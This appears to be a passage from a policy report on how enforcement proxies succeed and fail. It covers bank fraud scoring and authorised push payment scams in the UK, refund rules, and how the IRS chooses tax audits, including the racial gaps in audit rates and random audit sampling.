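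Examiners could make gaming harder by testing banks directly. They could send made-up laundering transactions through a bank without warning and see whether it reports them, much as undercover testers carried weapons through airport checkpoints. They could also have experienced investigators review a random sample of the bank's closed alerts and filed reports, without knowing which were which. This would show whether the bank was reporting activity that wasn't suspicious or closing alerts it should have reported. Neither test would catch laundering that the examiners hadn't thought of and the bank's software never flagged.

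## Payment fraud when the victim makes the payment

A bank that overlooks a stolen card usually has to refund the customer, whereas one that overlooks a launderer may pay a fine years later. Banks therefore have a direct financial reason to find card fraud as well as report it. They have mostly checked whether the person paying is the account holder, but that became a poor guide to fraud once criminals began persuading account holders to send the money themselves.

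### How a bank scores a payment

A woman in Leeds usually spends between £30 and £80 at a time, from the same phone. At 3 a.m. someone uses her card details on a new device to order a £900 laptop. Before the bank approves the payment, its software goes through three steps:

1. It gathers features of the payment, such as the amount compared with her usual spending, the device, the number of payments in the past hour and whether she has paid this seller before.
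2. A model turns the features into an estimate of the chance of fraud.
3. The software compares the estimate with a threshold. It then approves the payment, declines it, holds it for staff or asks for more proof of identity, such as a one-time passcode sent to her phone.

The threshold for stopping a payment depends on what each mistake costs. Suppose stopping one costs the bank £10 in staff time and lost goodwill. If the £900 laptop order has a 5% chance of being fraudulent, the expected loss is £45 and the bank should stop it, but at 1% the expected loss is £9 and the bank should let it through.

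European banks must complete instant euro transfers within ten seconds, so they have to screen each one while the customer waits. *KONTOGRAPH* (Abolfadl, 2026) describes an experimental screening system for such transfers that calculates 29 features. On an ordinary laptop processor, it took under 3 milliseconds for a typical payment and under 8 milliseconds for 99% of payments. Speed is therefore a smaller problem than finding out later whether the decisions were right.

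Many of the features measure how much a payment differs from the holder's habits, so the score largely estimates whether she is making the payment herself. This works well for stolen cards, because a payment she makes herself is probably legitimate.

### Payments that pass the identity checks

Suppose a retired man sees an advertisement for an investment fund and sends it £20,000, using his own phone, fingerprint and passcode. Every identity check correctly confirms that he is the account holder, but the fund doesn't exist.

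In authorised push payment fraud, a criminal tricks someone into sending him money. The payer "pushes" the money out of the account, whereas in a card purchase the seller's bank collects it. *Annual Fraud Report 2026*, from the British banking trade body UK Finance, divides these scams into two groups. In malicious redirection, the victim means to pay someone genuine, such as her solicitor, but a criminal gives her the wrong account details. In malicious payee fraud, the victim pays the person she meant to pay, but that person is a criminal.

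Some frauds fall between authorised and unauthorised. A criminal may ring a cardholder, pretend to work for her bank and persuade her to read out a one-time passcode, which he uses to add her card to his own phone. UK Finance counts his purchases as unauthorised because she never agreed to them, even though she gave him the passcode. Open Banking (2026), the British body that oversees payments made through third-party apps, reports that newer scams increasingly make the distinction less clear. A bank that trains separate models for the two kinds of fraud may therefore label similar cases differently.

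### Did stronger identity checks move fraud?

UK Finance argues that better authentication and detection are pushing criminals towards authorised fraud, in which victims make the payment themselves, according to The Paypers' *UK Finance* (2026). If that is the main explanation, authorised fraud should rise as unauthorised fraud falls. The table gives UK Finance's latest annual figures.

| Year | Unauthorised losses | Authorised losses | Unauthorised cases | Authorised cases |
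|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | £784m | £421m | 2.91m | 155,000 |
| 2021 | £730m | £583m | 2.91m | 196,000 |
| 2022 | £727m | £485m | 2.78m | 207,000 |
| 2023 | £709m | £460m | 2.73m | 232,000 |
| 2024 | £744m | £484m | 3.44m | 231,000 |
| 2025 | £703m | £576m | 3.81m | 248,000 |

Between 2020 and 2025, unauthorised losses fell by £80 million and authorised losses rose by £156 million. Even if the whole fall came from criminals switching to scams, that would explain only about half of the rise. The two kinds of loss moved in opposite directions in only two of the five years, 2021 and 2025.

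This test is crude because unauthorised losses might have grown a great deal without stronger checks. If so, more fraud moved to authorised payments than the fall in unauthorised losses suggests. Comparable figures for authorised fraud also begin only in 2020, so they don't cover the period when banks first introduced passcodes.

Losses from break-ins to online, telephone and mobile banking fell from £197 million in 2020 to £104 million in 2025. Criminals who can no longer break into accounts could instead ring the holders, pose as their bank and tell them to move their money to a "safe account", but losses to criminals posing as banks or the police also fell, from £91 million to £56 million, after a peak of £137 million in 2021. The growth in scam losses came mainly from investment scams, which doubled to £222 million, and purchase scams, which more than doubled to £118 million. These often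 begin with an advertisement or a fake listing, and the criminal doesn't need to know anything about the victim's bank account.

Criminals may also have switched from one type of authorised fraud to another. British banks now check whether the name a payer types matches the name on the receiving account. This helps against a criminal posing as a solicitor, but not against a fake investment firm that holds an account in its own name. Losses from malicious redirection fell by £81 million between 2020 and 2025, while losses to malicious payees rose by £237 million. If the whole £81 million had shifted to malicious payees, it would account for about a third of that rise.

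Criminals who continued to commit card fraud also adapted. Fraudulent purchases made online, by phone or by post rose from 1.44 million cases in 2016 to 3.20 million in 2025, but the average loss per case fell from £300 to £132, so total losses barely changed, from £432 million to £424 million. UK Finance credits authentication with reducing the loss per case, and says that criminals get past it by tricking people into revealing their passcodes.

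Over shorter periods, the trend can go in either direction. The Paypers reports that in the first half of 2026, authorised losses rose by 22% from a year earlier to £316 million, while unauthorised losses fell by 2%. Two years earlier, the trend seemed to be the opposite. Finextra's *APP fraud declines in H1; card not present cases up by 26%* (2024) reported a fall in authorised losses. Revisions can also change the apparent trend. Which?'s *Fraud losses hit £1.17bn for second year running* (2025) reported that authorised cases had fallen by 20% in 2024, but UK Finance's latest figures show a fall of only 0.4%.

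Some displacement is likely, but the scams that grew most could have grown without it. More people now use mobile banking, and 66% of authorised cases in 2025 began online. Some losses in the 2025 figures also came from scams that began years earlier.

### Late, false and missing labels

UK Finance counts a scam when the bank confirms it, which may be long after the payment. Someone who sees a laptop she didn't buy on her card statement will probably complain within weeks, but an investor may watch fake profits grow for a year before he tries to withdraw them. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), a review that the payments regulator commissioned, cites 594 investment cases handled by a claims company. They suggest that victims take up to 18 months on average to report the fraud, although people who hire a claims company may not be typical. In a January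 2025 survey, only half of scam victims had sought a refund.

Until a victim complains, the bank's records show the payment as genuine. Romance scams involve 9.7 payments on average, and the first ones are usually small. If the early payments look genuine, the criminal becomes an established payee, and the larger payments that follow look safer than they are.

Other labels are false because a customer disputes a payment that wasn't fraudulent. He may not recognise a shop's trading name, or his daughter may have used the card. He may be lying to get his money back. Or he may have paid a real builder who did a bad job, which is a civil dispute and not a scam. According to Frontier Economics, banks rejected only 0.2% of scam claims on the grounds that the customer was lying. A few banks suspected more customers of lying but couldn't prove it, so the true share is probably higher.

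A blocked payment may never get a reliable label. If a bank suspects that a card was stolen, it can ask the holder whether she made the purchase, and her answer is usually right. A scam victim will say that she made the payment and that it is genuine, because she believes it is. If the bank blocks it anyway and she gives up, nobody may ever learn whether it was a scam.

This uncertainty affects how well banks appear to be preventing fraud. UK Finance reports that banks prevented £1.68 billion of unauthorised fraud in 2025, or 70p of every £1 attempted. If a quarter of that £1.68 billion was genuine payments, the true figure would be 64p.

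### Learning from investigators and from complaints

The standard work on delayed labels is *Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018), by Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi, Caelen and colleagues. They used more than 75 million real card transactions made over three years. In their account, a bank gets some labels quickly from investigators, who check a small number of the highest-scoring payments each day. The other labels arrive later, when customers complain or when enough time has passed without a complaint.

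Dal Pozzolo and colleagues trained one model on the investigated cases and another on the late labels, then averaged the two scores. This produced more precise alerts than a single model trained on both. The investigated cases are unusual, since they all had high scores, and the late labels far outnumber them, so they have little influence on a single model. But they are also the most recent cases and the most like those that the system has to rank at the top.

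The method handles late complaints better than missing ones. It still counts a fraud as a genuine payment if the fraud neither scores highly nor leads to a complaint. Waiting for complaints also works better for card fraud than for an investment scam that takes 18 months to come to light.

Abolfadl shows how much unlabelled crimes can distort a test. He simulated 1.56 million payments, of which 2,995 were criminal, including some authorised push payment scams. A crime was labelled only if an older set of rules flagged it and a simulated investigator agreed; otherwise it was recorded as legitimate. Only 14.5% of the crimes were labelled, and those designed to evade detection were labelled about half as often as the others.

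Abolfadl's test data contained 303,129 payments, of which 44 were labelled as crimes. If crime was as common there as in the whole simulation, about 580 of the payments were criminal. A perfect detector that flagged exactly those 580 would appear to have a precision of 7.6%, because the other 536 were not labelled as crimes and would count as mistakes. The 14.5% follows from Abolfadl's assumptions, so it is not an estimate for real banks.

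Retraining, the usual response to new tricks, also depends on how fast labels arrive. In Frontier Economics' data for April to December 2023, about 80% of the scam losses known by late 2025 had been reported within six months of the payment. A bank that waits six months before training on a payment would have most of the labels, but its training data would leave out the latest six months of scams. If it trains on last month's payments, the data will include the new scams, but many of them will be labelled as genuine payments.

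### Letting some suspect payments through

A bank can estimate how many of the payments it blocks are fraudulent by releasing a few of them at random. Michael Manapat, then at the payments company Stripe, explained the method in a 2015 talk on evaluating fraud models. Suppose a bank blocks 10,000 card payments a month, worth £100 each, and releases 1% of them. If 40 of those 100 turn out to be fraudulent, the bank pays £4,000 in refunds and can estimate that about 40% of its blocks are correct, give or take roughly 10 percentage points.

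The bank can also use the released payments to train its next model, giving each one 100 times the usual weight because it stands for 100 blocked payments.

The method is much harder to justify for scams. The bank would be letting a customer send her savings to someone it suspects of being a criminal, and it might not learn the truth for a year or more. A safer version is to choose suspect payments at random for a thorough inquiry, as tax authorities do in random audits. Some British banks already have specialist staff who talk to customers about high-risk payments. Those conversations also produce labels, although a victim whom the scammer has coached well may mislead the staff. Little public evidence exists on how many banks use either version.

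### Scoring the recipient's account

The payer's behaviour may look normal in a scam, but the recipient's often does not. Criminals usually collect the money through a mule account, whose owner passes on stolen funds. The account may be a week old, receive money from several strangers and send it on within minutes. The bank that holds the account can see all this, while the victim's bank sees little more than the account name and number.

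In Abolfadl's simulation, one model assessed each payment separately, while another used the network of payments between accounts and each account's history. The second model ranked crimes far better, scoring 0.17 against 0.005 on a scale where 1 is perfect. But analysts could review only 200 alerts a day, and with that limit both models found 40 of the 44 labelled crimes. The better ranking would help most if the bank could review fewer alerts.

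Evidence from real banks is also encouraging. Frontier Economics compared the value of scam payments arriving at each firm, as a share of all its incoming transfers, before and after new refund rules took effect in October 2024. The five firms with the highest rates cut them by 52% to 94%, while the five with the lowest cut them by at most 23%, and in some cases not at all.

Part of this difference is probably chance. A firm with one of the worst rates in a nine-month period may have had an unusually bad nine months, so its rate would tend to fall anyway. But falls as large as 94% are hard to explain this way, and many firms said they had added checks on incoming money.

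Criminals can respond by moving the money through a second mule account at another bank. Fewer firms reported measures against these onward transfers. Banks that had refunded victims recovered only 16% of the money. Firms told Frontier Economics they still struggled to share data in real time.

### Making banks pay for missed scams

Before October 2024, British banks could choose whether to join a refund scheme. In 2023 its members refunded 68% of the money their customers lost to scams, while other firms refunded 17%. The bank that received the money usually paid nothing. Under rules that took effect that month, the victim's bank must normally refund her within five working days, and the receiving bank bears half the cost.

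The duty covers up to £85,000 per claim. The regulator originally planned a limit of £415,000, according to Which?'s *How scam refund rules are reducing fraud*. Banks can deduct up to £100, and they can refuse a customer who was grossly careless, unless a vulnerability affected her ability to protect herself. The duty doesn't cover card payments, international transfers or payments to cryptocurrency exchanges.

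Suppose a £2,000 transfer has a 2% chance of being a scam. The expected loss is £40, and the table shows how much of it each bank bears. The table assumes that the sending bank paid for all earlier refunds, that every victim now gets a full refund and that the banks recover nothing.

| | Before the duty | After the duty |
|---|---|---|
| Sending bank that refunded 17% | £6.80 | £20 |
| Sending bank that refunded 68% | £27.20 | £20 |
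| Receiving bank | £0 | £20 |

If holding the payment for a check costs £15, the first bank used to have no financial reason to do it, but now both it and the receiving bank do. The bank that already refunded most losses now has slightly less reason to check the payments its customers send, but a new reason to check the payments they receive. Firms' own accounts fit this fairly well. Firms outside the voluntary scheme more often described major new investment, while members mostly described improvements to existing controls and said the duty had strengthened the case for checking incoming money.

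Frontier Economics estimates that domestic scam losses through Faster Payments, the main system for British bank transfers, fell by 21%, or £73 million a year, compared with 2023. It counted scams by the date of payment and included only those reported within six months. UK Finance (2026) objected that this gives an incomplete picture of investment and romance scams, which victims report late. UK Finance's own figures, which count cases by the date the bank closed the claim, show losses from payments that victims authorised rising by £117 million between 2023 and 2025.

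The two results are compatible. Investment scams account for £114 million of that £117 million, and many of the payments in them probably predate the duty. Excluding investment scams, UK Finance's total was almost the same in both years (£352 million and £355 million), even though it includes international transfers, where losses were growing.

Frontier Economics' data stopped in September 2025, so it can't show whether the early fall in losses lasted. Losses from purchase scams rose by 24% in the first half of 2026. Delayed reporting can't explain much of that rise, because victims usually discover these scams quickly, when the goods don't arrive. LBC's *Jump in APP scam losses* (2026) reports a 25% rise in authorised cases of all types over the same period.

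It is also hard to say how much of the fall the duty caused, because it applied to every firm at once and left no comparison group. The larger falls at firms with high fraud rates support the view that the duty contributed, though the earlier caution about chance applies.

Some scams may have moved to payments that the duty doesn't cover. Frontier Economics estimates that between 2023 and 2025, personal losses rose from £21 million to £60 million through international transfers and from £59 million to £153 million through cryptocurrency exchanges, though the cryptocurrency increase had begun before the duty. Which? (2026) also points to transfers within the same bank, where reported scam payments more than tripled in 2025 but losses came to only £9 million.

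Displacement could cancel out most of the financial gain. The duty costs firms an estimated £44 million to £56 million a year in prevention and administration, against the £73 million fall in scams. Frontier Economics then adds £18 million for an assumed fall in late-reported scams, and subtracts the £39 million rise in international losses as if the duty had caused all of it. The result is between a loss of £4 million and a gain of £8 million. Frontier Economics still thinks the duty was probably worthwhile, because scams might have increased without it.

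Refunds to victims did rise, from 54% to 65% of all domestic scam losses. The Payment Systems Regulator (PSR, 2026) puts the share at 88% for losses that the duty covers.

Critics of refunds worry that customers will take less care if they expect to get their money back. The PSR has seen no sign that people have become much less cautious. Only 24% of consumers knew about the duty to refund in January 2025, so it had little chance to change their behaviour. The PSR plans a formal consultation on the policy in December 2026, according to its *APP scams policy roadmap* (2026).

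### AI-generated documents and voices

Refund rules give banks more reason to keep criminals from opening accounts. Someone who opens an account on a smartphone usually photographs an identity document and takes a selfie, and the bank's software checks that the two faces match. Some banks also use voice recognition to identify callers. These checks use a picture or a sound as a proxy for the presence of a real person, and AI can now generate both.

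In a foreword to UK Finance's report, BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin write that criminals use deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or sound) when opening accounts. They also describe "selfie injections", in which a criminal feeds false images into the identity check. Both firms sell fraud detection software, so they profit from concern about such attacks, and they give no figures for how often the attacks succeed.

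UK Finance's own data show no surge. Cases in which criminals used stolen or fake documents to open a card account in someone else's name fell 13% in 2025, to 21,141. Losses in telephone banking fell 53%, to £7.9 million. UK Finance calls voice recognition effective but also notes that fewer people now bank by phone.

These figures could miss some accounts that criminals open in invented names, because there is no real person who may eventually complain. If a criminal uses such an account only to receive stolen money, it may appear in the statistics as part of a scam, with no record that the holder never existed.

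In LBC's *£576.4m lost to authorised push payment scams in 2025* (2026), UK Finance says that AI also lowers the "barrier to entry" for scammers and lets them imitate celebrities or a victim's relatives. This is plausible, but the loss figures don't separate scams that used AI from those that didn't.

Banks can make forgery harder by relying less on appearance. They can read the chip in a passport, which carries a digital signature that an image generator can't produce, or check that a picture came directly from the phone's camera. They can also monitor activity on new accounts. None of these checks protects a genuine customer who hears a copy of her son's voice asking for money and sends it herself.

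## Tax audits that look for any error rather than the largest

Criminals who defraud bank customers adapt when banks improve their checks, but a tax office's proxy can fail even if taxpayers change nothing, because the office may have chosen the wrong outcome to predict. The IRS, the American tax agency, could build a model that predicts whether a tax return contains an error, or one that predicts how much tax is missing. It would audit different people and collect very different amounts of money depending on which model it used.

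### How the IRS chooses returns

Americans calculate their own tax and report it to the IRS on a return. Every year they underpay by roughly $440 billion, through both evasion and honest mistakes. The IRS audits about one return in 200. *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (Black, Elzayn and colleagues, 2022) describes three ways the IRS chooses returns to audit: statistical models, simple rules that flag a return automatically, and tips from people such as whistleblowers.

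The IRS has used models since the 1970s and keeps their details secret. The best-known one, the Discriminant Function, is a form of linear discriminant analysis. It weights each feature of a return and adds up the results into a score. A return with a high score is more likely to contain a significant error.

Auditors and researchers judge such a system partly by its no-change rate, the share of audits that find nothing, or less than a small sum such as $200. A no-change rate of 20% is the same as a precision of 80%. The IRS has good reasons to keep the rate low, since an audit that finds nothing wastes an examiner's time and puts an honest taxpayer through weeks of worry and paperwork. If the IRS holds back a refund during the audit, the taxpayer may struggle to pay the rent. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) adds that people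 can see such audits as unfair and may comply less afterwards.

### A likely small error or a possible large one

Suppose the IRS can audit only one of two returns. Return A has an 80% chance of containing a $500 error, and return B has a 30% chance of containing a $20,000 error. The IRS would audit A if it used a model that predicts whether a return contains any error, but B if the model predicted the amount. B's expected error is $6,000 (0.3 × $20,000), compared with $400 for A (0.8 × $500).

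The table shows what would happen, on average, if the IRS audited 100 returns of either kind.

| | 100 returns like A | 100 returns like B |
|---|---|---|
| Audits that find an error | 80 | 30 |
| No-change rate | 20% | 70% |
| Unpaid tax found | $40,000 | $600,000 |

The first model looks much better if the IRS counts only no-change audits. It would find one fifteenth of the money but spare 50 honest taxpayers an audit, so the IRS can't choose a model based on revenue alone.

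Both models could be perfectly accurate. A better model of the first kind would select returns with a 95% chance of a $300 error rather than B.

### More accurate models that found less money

Black and colleagues tested this using the results of about 71,900 random audits from 2010 to 2014, in which examiners had checked returns almost line by line. They trained models on three quarters of the returns and had each model rank the rest. They then simulated auditing the top 0.644%, the average audit rate in those years, and scaled the results up to the whole country, which gives about 1.1 million audits a year.

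Some of the models were classifiers, which predicted the chance of an error above $200, and others used regression to predict the size of the error. Gradient boosting and random forests both combine many decision trees and can pick up more complicated patterns than linear discriminant analysis.

| Model | What it predicts | No-change rate | Unpaid tax found per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear discriminant analysis | Any error | 12.8% | $6.1 billion |
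| Random forest | Any error | 3.5% | $3.1 billion |
| Gradient boosting | Any error | 4.2% | $4.1 billion |
| Random forest | Amount | 23.3% | $10.2 billion |
| Gradient boosting | Amount | 20.0% | $10.2 billion |
| Perfect knowledge of every error | Amount | 0% | $29.4 billion |

Replacing the simplest classifier with a random forest cut the no-change rate by almost three quarters but also halved the revenue. The random forest chose mostly people with lower-middle and middle incomes, and nobody from the top fifth.

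This is surprising, because the random audits show that high earners make more frequent and larger errors. Black and colleagues suggest that the errors of people on lower incomes are easier to predict. Suppose 60% of high earners misreport, but nothing on their returns distinguishes them from the other 40%, so the model gives every high earner a score of 60%. Only 40% of middle earners misreport, but the model can identify a small group of them whose returns are 97% likely to be wrong. If the IRS can audit fewer than one return in 100, the classifier selects only returns from this group.

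When the researchers trained the same kinds of model to predict the amount, audits shifted towards high earners and revenue rose to $10.2 billion, but the no-change rate also rose. Compared with the random forest classifier, the random forest that predicted amounts would audit about 220,000 more people a year who owed little or nothing and find about $7.2 billion more, or roughly $32,000 for each additional compliant person audited.

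Black and colleagues also tried adding fairness rules to the classifier. Requiring it to catch the same share of misreporters in every income group cut its revenue from $3.1 billion to $0.7 billion. A rule that the audit rate must never fall as income rises reduced revenue by only about $50 million, but revenue was still far below that of the models that predicted amounts. Changing the label from whether there was an error to its amount improved both revenue and the distribution of audits more than any of these rules.

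These results are a warning about how the IRS might modernise its models, but they don't explain why it was already auditing people on low incomes so often. In 2014 it audited people with incomes between about $6,700 and $26,000 at a higher rate than people in any higher tenth of the income scale. Linear discriminant analysis, the method closest to the IRS's own, mostly chose high earners in the simulation, so the high audit rate at low incomes must have had another cause.

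### When some audits cost much more than others

Cost may be one reason the IRS looks for any error rather than the largest. It does about 70% of its audits by mail, asking for documents that support one or two items on a return. Audits of high earners more often require a meeting with an experienced examiner. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) estimates that auditing someone who claims a tax credit for low earners costs about $370 in examiner time if the return has substantial business income and about $23 if it doesn't.

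These costs can reverse the choice between A and B. If B costs $370 to audit, $37,000 pays for 100 audits, which find $600,000. If A costs $23, the same money pays for about 1,600 audits, which find $640,000. The second plan brings in slightly more, but it puts 320 people with correct returns through an audit instead of 70.

The result depends heavily on the cost estimate. Bipartisan Policy Center's *Efforts to Address Equity and Efficiency in EITC Audits* says that the average audit of an EITC recipient takes five hours. At $25 an hour, A would cost $125 to audit, and $37,000 of audits would find only about $118,000.

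Black and colleagues reran their simulation with a budget of $125 million instead of a fixed number of audits. When they worked down each model's ranking until the money ran out, audits based on the random forest classifier found $3.7 billion, while those based on the regression model found $2.2 billion because each audit cost more. When they instead chose the returns with the highest predicted value per dollar of cost, almost everyone audited had a lower income, whichever model they used.

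The second approach found up to $21.1 billion, or $169 for every dollar spent, which is hard to believe. The researchers took the errors from thorough random audits but the costs from ordinary audits, which are usually much narrower. For example, a $23 letter about a child's address won't uncover everything a line-by-line audit would.

Studies of actual audits are more favourable to auditing high earners. Boning, Hendren and colleagues (2025), in *A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution*, found that an extra dollar spent auditing the top tenth of earners brings in more than $12, compared with $5 for people on below-median incomes. They took audit costs from the IRS's internal accounts, while Black and colleagues could count only examiners' time. Beer, Erard and colleagues (2025), in *Tax Audits and Their Effects on Tax Compliance*, found that face-to-face audits generally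 make people report more accurately afterwards, whereas mail audits, which are cheaper, sometimes make them report less accurately.

Mail audits also make the no-change rate look better than it is. If a taxpayer doesn't answer the letter, the IRS generally disallows the claim and records an error. Black and colleagues cite a study of mail audits in which up to 75% ended this way because the taxpayer didn't reply, sent too little evidence or never received the letter. Some of these people were probably entitled to the money. A model trained on such audits would partly learn to predict who doesn't answer letters.

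### Measuring a racial gap without data on race

Elzayn and colleagues studied about 148 million returns for 2014 and the 780,000 audits that followed. They wanted to know whether the IRS audited Black taxpayers more often than others, but tax returns don't record race.

The researchers therefore estimated the probability that each taxpayer was Black from their first name, surname and neighbourhood, using data on how common each is among Black people and among everyone else. They calculated the gap in audit rates between Black and non-Black taxpayers in two ways. In the first, they counted a taxpayer with a 70% probability of being Black as 0.7 of a Black taxpayer and 0.3 of a non-Black one. In the second, they fitted a straight line to the audit rates of people with different probabilities and compared its values at 0% and 100%.

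Suppose two neighbourhoods are the same size, one 90% Black and the other 10%, and the IRS audits 2% of Black taxpayers and 1% of others in both. The audit rates are 1.9% in the first neighbourhood and 1.1% in the second. The first method gives 1.82% for Black taxpayers and 1.18% for others, a gap of 0.64 percentage points, because it mixes the groups together. The second method gives the correct gap of one point. But if the IRS also audits people of both races more often in the first neighbourhood, perhaps because incomes are lower there, the second method counts that difference as part of the racial gap and overstates it.

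The true gap should therefore lie between the two estimates. To check this, Elzayn and colleagues matched about 2.5 million taxpayers to North Carolina voter records, in which people had stated their own race. Both methods erred in the expected directions.

The first method gives audit rates of 1.24% for Black taxpayers and 0.43% for others, a ratio of 2.9. The second gives a ratio of 4.7. Most of the gap arose among people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a payment to workers on low and middle incomes. Black taxpayers claim it more often, and the IRS audits claimants more often than most other taxpayers, but this explains only part of the gap. Among claimants alone, the IRS audited 3.00% of Black taxpayers and 1.04% of others.

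The IRS doesn't know taxpayers' race, and software chooses most EITC audits, so deliberate discrimination is an unlikely cause. Differences in how much people underpay don't explain the gap either, because the IRS audited Black claimants more often than other claimants who had underpaid by similar amounts.

### Which errors the IRS looks for

To find the cause, Elzayn and colleagues simulated different selection rules on EITC claimants from the random audits. Each rule selected 1.45% of claimants for audit, the same share the IRS audits. Some rules used the actual errors, which only a perfect model could predict, and others used a random forest's predictions.

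| Rule for choosing audits | Audit rate, Black claimants | Audit rate, other claimants | Average unpaid tax found per audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRS practice, 2014 | 3.00% | 1.04% | not given |
| Largest actual error of any kind | 0.74% | 1.63% | $22,578 |
| Largest predicted error of any kind | 0.45% | 1.71% | $10,164 |
| Largest actual overclaim of credits | 2.31% | 1.23% | $9,595 |
| Largest predicted overclaim of credits | 2.84% | 1.09% | $5,952 |

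Choosing audits to find the most unpaid tax would reverse the gap, whereas choosing them to find wrongly claimed refundable credits (credits the government pays even to people who owe no tax) produces audit rates very close to the IRS's own. The IRS's main system for choosing EITC audits, the Dependent Database, is designed to find people who aren't eligible for such credits.

The two targets lead auditors to different mistakes. Credits often depend on children, so a rule that looks for overclaimed credits mostly finds people who claimed a child they weren't entitled to. An audit found this error on about 27% of Black claimants' returns and 16% of others'. One likely reason is that people can't claim a live-in partner's child unless the couple are married, and Black Americans are less likely to be married.

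The largest errors come instead from business owners who earn far too much to qualify for the EITC but report so little that they appear to be poor. Most of what they owe is tax on the hidden income, so a rule that counts only credits gives low priority to these owners, who are disproportionately not Black.

The choice of target doesn't explain the whole gap. If the IRS knew who had overclaimed credits and audited the largest overclaims, the gap in audit rates would be about 1.1 percentage points, compared with almost 2 points in practice. Errors in prediction may account for some of the rest. The IRS uses birth certificates to check whether a taxpayer is related to a child, but the father's details are missing for 54% of the children claimed by Black taxpayers, compared with 37% for others. A father who is missing from the certificate may wrongly appear ineligible to claim his own child.

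An earlier version of the study placed more emphasis on the choice between predicting any error and predicting its size. Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2023) named three policies that tend to raise the audit rate of Black taxpayers: minimising the share of audits that result in no change, targeting wrongly claimed credits, and limiting audits of more complex EITC returns. According to Stanford HAI's *IRS Disproportionately Audits Black Taxpayers* (2023), a model that looked for any underpayment of at least $100 would select more Black taxpayers for audit than one that looked for the largest underpayments.

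The 2024 version treats the focus on credits as the main policy behind the gap. In its simulations, predicting any error instead of the amount widened the gap when the target was all unpaid tax, but narrowed it when the target was overclaimed credits. Since the IRS mainly looks for overclaimed credits among these taxpayers, minimising the no-change rate doesn't explain the gap in the IRS's 2014 audits. Elzayn and colleagues published the study in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2025 and kept the estimate of 2.9 to 4.7 times.

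### Why the IRS checks credits so closely

The IRS's focus on the EITC has political origins. In 1997 House Republicans agreed to preserve funding for the credit, and in return the Clinton administration agreed to enforce its rules more strictly. Officials estimate that about a quarter of EITC payments are still improper, and the government lists the EITC and two other refundable credits as programmes at high risk of such payments. The IRS also conducts about two thirds of EITC audits before it pays the refund, since withholding money is usually easier than recovering it later.

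These are reasonable grounds for checking credits, but they don't require the IRS to prioritize credits over other unpaid tax. Elzayn and colleagues point out that federal law requires the agency to measure improper payments through research audits but lets it decide how many ordinary audits to devote to them.

Changing the target would be expensive, however. If the IRS kept auditing the same number of EITC claimants but looked for all unpaid tax, returns with substantial business income would rise from 3% to 93% of those audited, and the audits would cost almost ten times as much. Elzayn and colleagues estimate that the extra tax found would more than cover this, but the IRS would also need examiners with the right training. Between 2010 and 2019, it lost 25–40% of the staff who do in-person audits, compared with 15% of those who do them by mail.

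In September 2023 the IRS commissioner told the chairman of the Senate Finance Committee that the agency would substantially reduce mail audits focused on the EITC and several other credits. It also planned to study whether it could check more business deductions by mail, which would make those audits cheaper. Fewer EITC audits would mean fewer audits of Black taxpayers, but if the IRS still chose EITC returns to audit in the same way, Black claimants could remain about three times as likely as other claimants to be audited.

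### What random audits measure

Both studies could compare selection rules only because the IRS audits some taxpayers at random. Its ordinary audits produce selective labels, so a model trained only on them could keep missing a new kind of evasion indefinitely.

The National Research Program selects roughly 15,000 returns a year for audit. It divides taxpayers into groups by income and the credits they claim, then draws a random sample from each group. Because it samples some groups more heavily than others, researchers weight the results to represent the whole population. The IRS uses the results to estimate how much tax goes unpaid and how many credit payments are improper, and to identify new problems. It also trains the Discriminant Function on these audits alone, so the model's labels don't depend on which returns it flagged earlier.

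The IRS audits some returns at random, mainly to learn what its other audits miss, whereas random searches at airports make it harder for attackers to test a profile. Random audits are expensive because examiners check nearly everything on a return, and many of the people they examine have done nothing wrong. When Henderson and colleagues simulated purely random selection from the programme's data, 53% of audits found less than $200. The IRS also gives up the larger sums it could have found by assigning the same examiners to suspicious returns. The number of random audits has been falling, and the IRS is under pressure to cut it further.

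Random audits still miss evasion that examiners can't detect, and earlier research found that this includes some evasion by people with the highest incomes. High earners' true errors are therefore probably larger than those recorded in the data, which strengthens the case for models that predict the size of errors.

### Combining revenue with measurement

Henderson and colleagues asked whether the IRS could use the same audits to collect tax and to measure how much goes unpaid. Their method, Adaptive Bin Sampling, works as follows:

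1. A model predicts how much unpaid tax an audit of each return would find.
2. The method sorts returns into bins with similar predictions.
3. It picks a bin at random, with riskier bins more likely to come up, and then picks a return at random from within the bin. It repeats this until the budget runs out.
4. After the audits, it gives each result a weight equal to one divided by that return's chance of selection.

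Suppose there are 1,000 returns. The 100 in the high-risk bin are each missing $5,000 on average, and the other 900 are each missing $200, so the true average is $680. The IRS audits 40 high-risk returns and 10 low-risk ones and finds $202,000, while 50 purely random audits would find about $34,000. The simple average of the 50 results is $4,040, far above the true average. To correct this, each high-risk audit is counted as 2.5 returns and each low-risk audit as 90. The estimated total is then $500,000 + $180,000 = $680,000, or $680 per return.

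The drawback is that the ten low-risk audits have to represent 900 people. If one of them turned up a $9,000 error, the estimated average would rise by about $800. Auditing more low-risk returns would make the estimate steadier but bring in less money, and the method has a setting that controls this trade-off.

Henderson and colleagues tested several methods on the random audits from 2006 to 2014, treating them as the whole population. Each method could choose 600 returns a year from more than 10,000. The results were available only after a year's delay, so every method began with two years of random selection. The table gives the average results of 20 runs. Bias is how far the estimates of unpaid tax were from the truth on average, and spread is how much they varied between runs.

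| How the method chooses returns | Unpaid tax found | Bias | Spread | No-change rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entirely at random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |
| Highest predictions only | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Highest predictions plus some random audits | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling, set for revenue | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
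| Adaptive Bin Sampling, set for a steadier estimate | $40.5 million | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |

Audits chosen by Adaptive Bin Sampling found more than three times as much money as audits chosen at random, and about 95% as much as always choosing the highest predictions. The small remaining bias is due to chance, since the weights make the estimate correct on average.

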